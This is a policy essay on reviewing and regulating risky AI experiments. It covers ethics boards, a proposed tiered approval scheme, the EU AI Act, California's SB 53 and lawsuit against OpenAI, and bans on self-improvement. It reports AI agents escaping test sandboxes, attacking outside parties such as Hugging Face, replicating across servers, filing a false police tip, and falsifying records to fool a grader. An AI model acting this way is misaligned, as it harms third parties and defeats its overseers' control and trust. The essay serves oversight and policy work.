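### Who counts as a human subject

Universities already have ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States. Federal rules there define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. A board may therefore conclude that a study of a computer program has no human subject and needs no review. The rules also tell boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so a board could follow them and never ask about the dental clinic or about who might use the log of a successful replication.

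In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip a security flaw into the Linux operating system by hiding it in a small, apparently helpful correction. They sent three of these flawed corrections, which they called "hypocrite commits", from anonymous email addresses to the programmers who maintain the system. None of the three got into Linux. The researchers explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout.

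Four reviewers for IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, placed the paper among the top 5% of submissions, according to a statement by the conference's program committee (2021). One of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. When outsiders complained in November 2020, the conference chairs asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics board, although the experiment had finished long before. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research and was therefore outside its authority, and the conference kept the paper.

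In April 2021, poor corrections from another project by the same group revived the dispute, and Linux's maintainers banned the whole university from contributing. The conference committee then read the documents the ethics board had seen and found that the researchers had told the board too little about the experiment. Committee members still disagreed over whether the maintainers were human subjects, but they were certain that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected. They also thought the researchers could have learned at least as much from an experiment on a simulated software project, with far less potential for harm. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

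The flawed code did no damage, but maintainers lost trust in the university and set about reverting and rechecking 190 of its earlier contributions, which the researchers say they had made in good faith. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 programmers whom the Linux Foundation's advisory board thanked for rechecking code.

Michael Oakes, the university's interim head of research, had led ethics boards for 20 years. In Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021), he argued that the computer science department should oversee such work instead of an ethics board. He had a point about expertise, since few ethics board members could say what a flawed correction might do to an operating system. But a department that reviews its own staff shares their interest in publishing, and the Linux maintainers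 would have had no say in its decisions either.

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which adapted medical research ethics to computing, had already proposed a better test of what needs review. The test is whether a study could harm anyone, including people who are not its subjects. The report kept the three established principles of respect for persons, beneficence (which includes weighing harms against benefits) and justice, and added respect for law and the public interest. Its approach begins with a list of everyone the work could affect, such as the users and owners of a network and criminals who might read the results. Under this test, a board would have to consider the Linux maintainers, the dental clinic, and the open-source maintainer whom one of AISI's test agents pressed in July 2026 to accept malicious code.

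*The Menlo Report* had no means of enforcement, though, and the US Department of Homeland Security, which funded it, has since marked it as archived without naming a replacement. For *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. They found that only 36 papers named *The Menlo Report* and 839 didn't discuss ethics at all. Many of the 839 were theoretical papers or system designs that put nobody at obvious risk, which makes the omission less alarming. Still, only 159 papers in the full set discussed balancing or reducing risks.

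Conferences have tried to fill the gap with ethics committees, but these see a study only when researchers submit a paper about it. The organisers of NAACL, an AI language conference, concluded in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* that ethics review should happen before submission as far as possible, ideally while researchers are designing the study. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, interviewed 20 security researchers and heard of a service that had offered early ethics advice, which its organisers dropped because few people used it. One interviewee suspected that the researchers who most needed advice were those who had not thought about ethics. A review that researchers must seek out themselves will therefore miss many of the worst cases.

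### Reviews that come before the work

Stanford University does not release the money for certain AI grants until the project has completed an ethics review. According to the university's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the idea began when the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that ethics boards looked at risks to human subjects but not at risks to society. Under the resulting Ethics and Society Review, applicants write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines discusses the statement with them and may ask for changes.

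The panel dealt with 41 proposals in its first year. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, report that all the researchers they surveyed were willing to use the process again, and that 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. That is a good result for a new requirement, but the survey measured researchers' opinions of the process, and nobody knows whether the review prevented any harm. The process had run for five years as a condition of the grants when Waeiss, Huang and colleagues wrote *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics*, so the university at least considered it worth keeping. The panel's power comes from withholding grant money, so it has no power over a company that pays for its own experiments.

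Biosafety committees are closer to what dangerous AI tests need, because they examine how a laboratory will contain its material. They grew out of a moratorium in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks together. They lifted the moratorium after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a case in which scientists avoided the unilateralist's curse by deciding as a group.

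The guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the next year still govern such work at institutions that receive NIH money for it. Each institution needs a committee of at least five people, including at least two who have no other connection with the institution. Much low-risk work is exempt. Researchers must notify the committee when they start some experiments and get its approval before starting others, and a few experiments also need approval at national level. This grading lets committees spend their time on the experiments that could do the most damage. The main weakness is that most members usually work for the institution that wants the research done. Since June 2025 institutions have had to publish their committees' minutes, which makes a lax committee easier to spot.

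American oversight of gain-of-function research has been much less stable. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers to pause ongoing work of this kind. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which a panel reviewed the riskiest proposals before the department funded them. The funding agency chose which proposals to send to the panel, which reviewed only three projects in the first few years. Critics complained that the department kept the reviewers' names secret.

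In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, which took effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and giving officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. The deadline passed that September without one, so laboratories had no settled standard for ending the suspension.

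Under the 2017 framework, a proposal reached the panel only if the agency that wanted to fund it judged it dangerous enough to refer. A similar rule for AI would let each company decide which of its own tests deserved scrutiny. The framework also covered only research that the department paid for. The same limit would exclude most of the riskiest AI experiments, because companies pay for those themselves.

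### A tiered review for AI experiments

An approval scheme for AI experiments could borrow its grading system from biosafety committees and the question of who might be harmed from *The Menlo Report*. The table sketches a scheme with three approval routes.

| Route | Which experiments take it | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sealed sandbox, a model no stronger than public ones, and no attack, escape or replication task | One colleague from outside the project | Two working days | To the local committee |
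| Local committee | Any attack, escape or replication task; any live internet access; any training meant to make a model misbehave | Five people, two of them from other institutions | Ten working days | To the outside panel |
| Outside panel | Attack, escape or replication tasks for an unreleased frontier model with reduced safeguards; attempts to make a model better at these than any existing one | Seven people, none of them paid by the developer | Twenty working days, or three in an emergency | Once, to a panel with different members |

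An experiment that fits more than one row takes the stricter route. The route depends on facts that anyone can check, such as whether the agent has an internet connection, because researchers' own sense of danger is unreliable. An interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that the papers with the most ethical problems are "the ones that don't realize that ethics is applicable". The test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police probably looked harmless to the people who planned it. Because it used live websites, this scheme would have sent it to a local committee, where someone might have asked why it couldn't use saved copies of the pages.

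The local committee needs an engineer who understands sandboxes, a computer security specialist and someone who has run capability tests. One of the outside members should represent the people a failed test could affect, and might maintain open-source software or work for a company that rents out servers. This person should not have a veto, because one cautious member could then block a large share of good experiments. A better rule would let any member who disagrees with an approval send the proposal once to the outside panel, which decides by majority.

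A team that loses an appeal should not be able to take the experiment to another committee. Otherwise the most permissive committee would decide for everyone, which is the unilateralist's curse at the level of committees. This already happens at conferences. Hantke and colleagues interviewed someone who had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. A confidential register of refusals, open to every committee, would make it much harder to shop for approval within one country, but the problem would remain between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national rules, the country that views an experiment most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

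An approval also has to expire, because it will go out of date as models improve, as AISI's judgment about internet access did. A committee could approve a type of test once for any model up to a stated level of ability, and review the approval when a new model passes that level. If the committee measured ability by METR's time horizon and allowed one doubling before each review, it would have to renew the approval about three times a year at the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling.

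Companies would need a reason to take part in review. A developer can make review a condition of access to its models, just as Anthropic already imposes containment rules on outside testers, but nobody can impose that condition on the developer itself. Public funders and insurers could refuse to support unreviewed tests, or a law could make approval compulsory.

### Three experiments under the scheme

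**A small self-modifying agent.** The five university researchers whose agent rewrites its own scaffold would need to file only a notice, because they use an open model of moderate ability on machines with no outside connection. A full committee review would take up five people's time and protect almost nobody. The colleague who reads the notice should check that the agent cannot alter its own controls and that the group has written its stop rules. If so, the group can begin within two days. The approval would lapse if the group connected the agent to the internet or switched to a much stronger model.

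Suppose a team wants to use an open model to repeat Palisade's experiment, in which an agent copied itself along a chain of rented servers in four countries. Because the experiment involves replication, the proposal would go to a local committee. The committee would first ask what a repetition would add, since several groups have already shown that such copying is possible. The team might answer that it wants to learn whether a server company's ordinary monitoring would detect the copies. That is a useful question, and it suggests that the server companies should be involved. *The Menlo Report* notes that the owner of a network can sometimes consent on behalf of users whom researchers cannot ask one by one. The committee could require written consent from every server company and a firewall, outside the agent's control, that lets each machine connect only to the others in the chain.

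Because the model's weights are public, no provider could cut off a copy that escaped, so the committee should also see an automatic shutdown working before the first run. It might immediately approve a version on the team's own machines and withhold approval for the rented servers until the consents arrive. The same application should include the publication plan, because a record of the agent taking over one machine after another would be useful to criminals.

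**An escape test on an unreleased frontier model.** Juniper's developer wants to test before release whether Juniper can break out of the sandbox customers will run it in. The filters will be off, so the proposal goes to the outside panel. The case for the test is strong because the developer can still change the sandbox or delay the release. The panel would want a second enclosure around the first with no connection to anything else, planted weaknesses so that Juniper can succeed without cheating, and an instruction that Juniper may report failure. The panel could also approve 20 runs at first, and the rest only after two of its members have read the records. It would then learn of any attempt to get through the outer enclosure in those first runs before approving more.

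OpenAI's test of July 2026 is a harder case for the scheme because it was a hacking test and nobody had planned an escape. It would still have gone to the outside panel, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. The panel would probably not have found the flaws in the shared software service, which OpenAI's own staff had missed. But it could have seen from the written plan that OpenAI's models had never solved many of the tasks, and that the monitoring OpenAI uses in its products would be switched off. Either fact should have prompted questions. The scheme might have helped more on July 7, when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after the agents had knocked out the service. If a serious fault suspended the approval, the company would have had to explain to outsiders why it was safe to continue.

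### Delay, scarce experts and secrecy

A safety researcher might reasonably object to this scheme because it would make a team wait for permission to test whether a model is dangerous, while the company that built the model could keep making it more capable without asking anyone. Testing time is already short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside testers, Apollo Research and AISI, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A panel that took 20 working days to review each such test would in effect forbid it.

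Approving types of test in advance avoids most of that delay. An institute that tests every new model for replication could have its method approved once, then start testing the day it receives a model, provided the model is within the approved range. The three-day emergency route is for models outside that range, which are the most capable ones. Delay does the most harm there, but review is also most useful. If the panel often missed its deadlines, developers might release models untested.

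The complaint about unequal treatment is also partly right. If a scheme covered only experiments labelled as safety research, companies would have a reason to label them as something else. The same conditions should therefore apply to training and product development, since a training run that gives an unreleased model internet access can harm people outside the company, as a test can. Even then, a developer could train a much stronger model in a sealed environment without any review. Reviewing experiments one at a time cannot settle whether a company should build such a model.

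Finding reviewers will be difficult because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, but the workload is manageable. If the outside panel's seven members each spent 20 hours per proposal on 50 proposals a year, they would work 7,000 hours in total, or about four full-time jobs. Government institutes, universities and independent testing groups could supply enough reviewers if somebody paid for their time. Company employees could answer the panel's questions without voting.

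Not every member of a review committee needs to be an expert on AI. USENIX Security paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025, and the people who described this to Hantke and colleagues thought it worked well. An outsider can ask who owns the computers an agent might reach, and an engineer can judge whether the answer makes sense. Local committees may be harder to staff because every institution that runs such tests would need one, though small institutions could share a committee.

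Overworked reviewers tend to encourage empty paperwork. After USENIX Security required an ethics section for its 2025 conference, it rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Some authors told Hantke and colleagues that they copied the wording from other papers or had a language model write it. Applications for dangerous tests should therefore include evidence that is hard to fake with prose, such as the output of a program that tried and failed to reach the internet from inside the sandbox.

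Secrecy could make a review worthless, as the Minnesota board's decision on incomplete information shows. AI companies have much more to hide than universities, including how they train their models and where their security is weak. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators can only send requests to a model and read its replies, with minimal information about how it works. At the highest, they can inspect and retrain the model and receive comprehensive information about it. Charnock and colleagues also suggest protecting secrets with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away.

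People reviewing an experiment need less access than people evaluating a model. They need to see how the sandbox connects to other systems, the agent's instructions, which tasks have a known solution and what went wrong in earlier tests, but they rarely need the weights or the training methods. A developer could show them most of what they need in a reading room in a day. The developer might still leave something out, and the reviewers could not easily tell. The agreement could give them the right to attend the isolation check and to question the engineers who would be on call, without a manager choosing who answers. If the developer refused, the panel could reject the proposal for lack of information, and it could publish the number of such refusals each year without revealing what the experiments were.

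## What the law requires and what bans have been proposed

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI requires a company to get approval for a dangerous experiment before running it. Both laws deal mainly with models that companies release or put into use, and capability tests usually happen before then. Some members of the US Congress want to regulate that earlier stage, and others want to ban self-improving AI altogether.

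### Two research exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers AI that companies sell or put into use in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model until its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

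Article 2(8) is the main obstacle to using the Act against the companies whose agents attacked outsiders in 2026. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), some lawyers think the article puts testing beyond the Act's reach. Its wording supports them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, and they were taking part in a test.

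The contrary argument is based on the duties that come with selling a powerful model. A provider must assess and reduce the serious risks its model poses. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that this duty covers the model's whole life, including development before release. A company that releases a model could therefore have broken the law by assessing its risks badly beforehand, and an accident during testing would be evidence of that. But if the company never releases the model or puts it to use, the duty may never apply.

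A model can also come under the Act without being released, because a provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union. Pistillo argues that if a company builds its model into an agent and its staff start using that agent for their work, the testing stage is over and the Act applies. A company could reply that it uses the agent only in California, not in the Union. Even on Pistillo's reading, testing before any internal use remains exempt.

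The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on live websites fits that definition poorly, because it was a hacking exercise with a connection left open by accident.

Article 2(6) is narrower, because a company that plans to sell a model can hardly claim that science was its only purpose. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the five university researchers with a sealed server would easily qualify, unlike a company testing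 its next product. The EU's data protection law supports a broader reading, because it counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific.

The lawyers probably have the better argument about an unreleased model in a sandbox, but their argument is weaker for a model already on sale in the EU. Oddly, this means the Act would apply more readily to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran only a few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, than to the more dangerous model that ran the rest.

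### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission may soon test these arguments. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests cover outside evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

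By December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had also asked whether the agents reached any EU-based organisations. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

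The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Its enforcement powers took effect only on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. The best-known incidents happened in July, so the companies may also argue that the Commission cannot punish them for conduct before that date.

### What California asks companies to report

California's law, SB 53, is more explicit about what companies do with a model before release. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework that covers how it manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

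The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a developer that runs hacking tests has to consider it.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

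- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most of the 2026 incidents don't fit this list well because nobody was hurt. If Juniper's copy made the dental clinic lose a week of appointments, Juniper's developer would probably have nothing to report. The Hugging Face attack might count as deception because some of the agents falsified records to fool the grader. But it would count only if someone decided that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to make that decision.

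A reporting rule based on injuries misses most of the accidents that testers could learn from. Requiring reports whenever a test reaches an outside party would be simpler and would not require the developer to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California applies its law matters beyond the state. A gap in its reporting rules could therefore spread to other laws.

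### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The office also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about how safely it worked. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

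The suit relies on California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. Neither generally requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

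California's complaint that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" the protections of its released products while it experiments with its models could affect other testers, who have to do the same to learn what a model can do. If a court treated reduced safeguards as wrongful in themselves, thorough capability tests would be legally very risky. If the court instead faulted OpenAI for removing protections without putting adequate containment in their place, testers would have a standard they could meet.

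The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and heavily edited documents. If the case goes forward, the state could seek records that OpenAI kept out of the independent investigation in August, such as those on how its safeguards performed. OpenAI has yet to answer most of these allegations in court.

### An intrusion that no human ordered

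Laws against hacking generally require a guilty state of mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the people who ran it had the required intent or knowledge.

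If a member of the institute's staff told Juniper to break into the dental clinic, the law would treat the employee as the intruder and Juniper as a tool, like any other hacking program. If the staff left a connection open by mistake and Juniper found the clinic on its own, the main offences probably wouldn't apply, because nobody intended the access. Both laws also have offences that cover reckless damage, but the American one requires intentional access and the British one requires knowledge that the act was unauthorised, so carelessness alone is usually not enough.

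The difficult case is a test that continues after staff have seen a warning. Suppose an engineer sees Juniper probing the clinic's server and lets it continue because the results are due in the morning. A prosecutor could argue that knowingly leaving the test running amounts to intending the access. A defence lawyer would answer that tolerating a risk is different from wanting the result. A written stop rule would strengthen the prosecution's case, since it would show that the staff knew when they had to stop.

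The clinic could sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. The clinic would have to show that the institute owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused its loss. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the clinic might recover the cost of repairing its server but not its lost income. Published rules such as Anthropic's requirements for outside testers could help the clinic show what a reasonable institute would have done.

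Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). Criminal law does not yet reflect that view very well. It was easier to assume that a person was behind every intrusion when programs did only what somebody had written them to do.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

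Outside researchers have the opposite worry, that the law might punish them for careful work. Many AI companies' terms of use forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tests those safeguards this way may lose an account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend their accounts, and independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies.

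The idea comes from computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research.

This kind of safe harbour protects the researcher only against the company that grants it. Even if a model's developer promises not to sue the institute, the dental clinic still can, and it should be able to, since it never agreed to the test. The proposal suits a researcher who studies how a hosted model responds to harmful requests, but it gives little protection to a team whose agent might reach strangers.

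Congress could pass a broader safe harbour that also shields testers from criminal charges after an accident, which would encourage them to report accidents quickly. This protection should depend on conditions that a court can check, such as prior review, a closed connection and prompt notice to anyone affected. Testers should also remain liable for compensation. Otherwise the public would bear the cost of careless tests, and testers would have less reason to prevent them.

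### Three bills and what they would do before release

The three main bills on frontier AI in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its three sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline on November 19.

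| Bill | Who would test models | When the government could step in | Limits on development itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | When it finds a model dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release, which would need approval | No direct rule on self-improvement |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal or external deployment | Limits on capability growth; required human oversight |

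A rule that applies only at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was not about to release the research model responsible for most of it. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to preventing such an attack, since evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it. But those tests carry the same danger as any others, and government evaluators can have accidents too, as AISI's hacking test showed. The evaluators would therefore need containment rules at least as strict as those they enforce.

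The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The dental clinic would no longer have to prove what anyone at the institute intended. It would be less clear who should pay when a developer supplies the model and an outside tester leaves the connection open, as happened with Anthropic and Irregular. Outside testers have less reason to be careful if the developer always pays, but small institutes may stop testing if the tester always does. The developer and the tester could divide the cost by contract, provided the clinic can claim the full amount from either.

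The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a time horizon of 27 hours would double five times in that period, to 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but rules written for today's agents could be badly out of date before they apply.

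### Proposals to ban self-improvement

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. None of the Senate AI proposals covered in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had a timetable for a vote as of September.

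An older proposal dates from March 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, produced a statement in Beijing that set out several red lines for AI. Under one of them, no AI should "be able to" replicate or upgrade itself unless people had expressly agreed to it and helped. The rule applied to exact copies and also to new systems at least about as capable as the original.

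The phrase "be able to" makes this rule very demanding because, read strictly, it forbids an ability even if a system never uses it. The Fudan and Palisade experiments suggest that some publicly available models already have much of that ability, at least where machines are badly secured. A rule against copying without approval would be easier to obey, because a developer can withhold permission more reliably than remove a skill.

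### What would count as self-improvement

A ban on self-improvement research would have to define what it covers. Foom, an online magazine about AI, argued in an article on a 2026 workshop that the methods researchers describe as self-improvement differ so much technically that nobody can assess their safety as a group.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), an AI researcher and game theorist, describes asking a publicly available model to train a language model from scratch, using whatever computing power it had. The model did so without further help. When Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried many, and some seem to have worked. An AI had designed and improved another AI, but the new model was far weaker than the one that built it, and nothing in this small experiment could lead to an intelligence explosion.

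Much depends on the wording, as three activities show: an agent rewriting its own prompts and tools, a model writing code to train its successor while engineers check the work, and a laboratory testing whether a model could do either of these alone.

| Possible wording of a ban | Agent tuning its own prompts | Model writing training code under supervision | Laboratory testing for these abilities |
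|---|---|---|---|
| No AI may improve itself or another AI | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal once the model succeeds |
| No AI may do so without human approval | Legal if somebody approved it | Legal | Legal if the approval covers the test |
| No AI may build a more capable successor without meaningful human oversight | Legal | Legal | Legal unless it produces such a successor |

The broadest wording would outlaw ordinary software work, including much of what AI companies do every day. The magazine Reason similarly argued in a November headline that the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalise today's AI. If a law required approval, a single signature could cover a year of unsupervised changes. In Ganesan's autonomous runs, for example, a person had decided to let the agents proceed without further approval. A regulator might or might not count that decision as approval.

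The narrowest wording comes closest to the real danger, but it depends on the word "meaningful". Conitzer asks what would happen if an AI did all the work and people only supplied hardware or approved its proposals. They might approve steps they no longer understood because the AI argued that they were safe. Conitzer compares these people to a judge who sees only that a computer has labelled a defendant high-risk. The judge still makes the decision but has little basis for disagreeing.

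A law could make oversight easier to check by requiring specific acts. For each new model, a named engineer might have to explain in writing what changed from the last one, why the change works, and which results would have led the company to stop. If nobody at the company could write that explanation without asking the AI, the oversight would no longer be meaningful. Inspectors could learn more by questioning the engineer than by checking for a signature.

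### Why a ban needs an exemption for tests

If the law forbids a laboratory to test whether its model can improve itself, neither a careful developer nor a regulator can find out how close the model is to doing so. The Beijing signatories recognised this and asked developers to show convincingly, for example through rigorous tests, that their systems would not cross the red lines, so their proposal could not work without capability tests.

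Regulators depend on such tests more for some rules than for others. If the law forbids companies from building a successor system without human oversight, inspectors can check computing records and approvals and interview staff, without running a dangerous experiment. If it forbids models from having a certain ability, inspectors have no good substitute for a test. This is another reason for a ban to cover what companies do rather than what models could do.

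An exemption for tests could become a loophole, since a company might call its whole development programme a test. Legislators could prevent this by limiting what a test may produce. For instance, they could cap the computing power for each experiment, require the laboratory to delete any resulting model, and forbid it to use that model for other work. Such a cap might allow Anthropic's regular test of how well Claude speeds up the training of a small AI model, but it would rule out a full-scale training run.

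The cap would limit the model that comes out of the test but not what the laboratory learns. If Juniper discovers a better training method on a small model, the laboratory can delete the model and still use the method on a large one. The law could require the laboratory to report such a method to the regulator before using it in a product. This would warn the regulator, but the rule would be difficult to enforce because researchers would easily remember the method and its use would be hard to trace.

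### Arguments over restriction

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Foom that it was "completely wild and crazy" for a major conference to host a workshop on recursive self-improvement. Krueger thought the field was treating the subject like an obscure mathematical problem and neglecting its effect on society. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that they could have emphasised safety more, but thought self-improvement was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods.

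The reply is reasonable for an agent that adjusts its own prompts, but much less reasonable for an automated laboratory that trains its own successors. Only capability tests can show whether the work is still at an early stage. Anyone who argues for waiting because the danger is distant therefore needs a plan for noticing when it no longer is.

Some people who support restriction cannot say under what conditions self-improvement would be safe. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list those conditions. One person withdrew because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing security flaws to making sure an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

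Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so much because people were imagining different outcomes. Some expected a much stronger version of today's AI that still worked mainly through computers. Others expected AI that ran factories and robots on its own but reasoned in ways people could follow, and others expected AI that people could not understand at all. Better computer security would help a lot in the first case and very little in the last. Conitzer argues that nobody can claim self-improvement is safe until researchers can say which outcome is likely.

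Opponents of a ban can answer that people might need advanced AI to solve the safety problem. Many researchers hope to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people want, and a broad ban might block that too. Conitzer agrees that AI can help but doubts that people can hand over the whole task, because whoever builds the final automated researcher has to get its goals right, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. The people Conitzer met who were most enthusiastic about automating alignment research did not feel ready for recursive self-improvement either.

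A middle option is to slow development, which is often called pacing, as in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, and in an article OpenAI published the following month. The SAFE AI Act would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

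A regulator can tighten or relax a speed limit as evidence comes in. But a speed limit depends even more heavily on testing than a ban does, because it requires measuring how capable each model is. Companies would then have a reason to test badly, since a model that performed poorly because its testers gave it weak tools would appear to be within the limit. Outsiders should therefore run the tests that determine compliance, or at least be able to repeat them.

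### Two parties deciding whether to begin

The most common argument against stopping is that a competitor will go ahead anyway. At the FAR.AI event, some people called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Others disagreed. Conitzer built a simple game to find out when the description is right.

Two parties, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1. Each start also causes expected damage *r*, which both parties suffer in full. If neither starts, both get 0. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If both start and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2*r*.

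Starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other party does, so each will start if *r* is below 1. But both starting is better than neither starting only if *r* is below 1/2. When *r* is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In Conitzer's example, *r* is 3/4, so both start and each ends up with −1/2, although each would have had 0 if neither had started. If *r* is above 1, starting is a bad idea even for a party that cares only about itself.

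Recursive self-improvement might be either always disastrous or never disastrous, with nobody knowing which. A second start would then add no danger, so each party would get 1 − *r* if both started. The table compares this version with the one in which each start adds risk.

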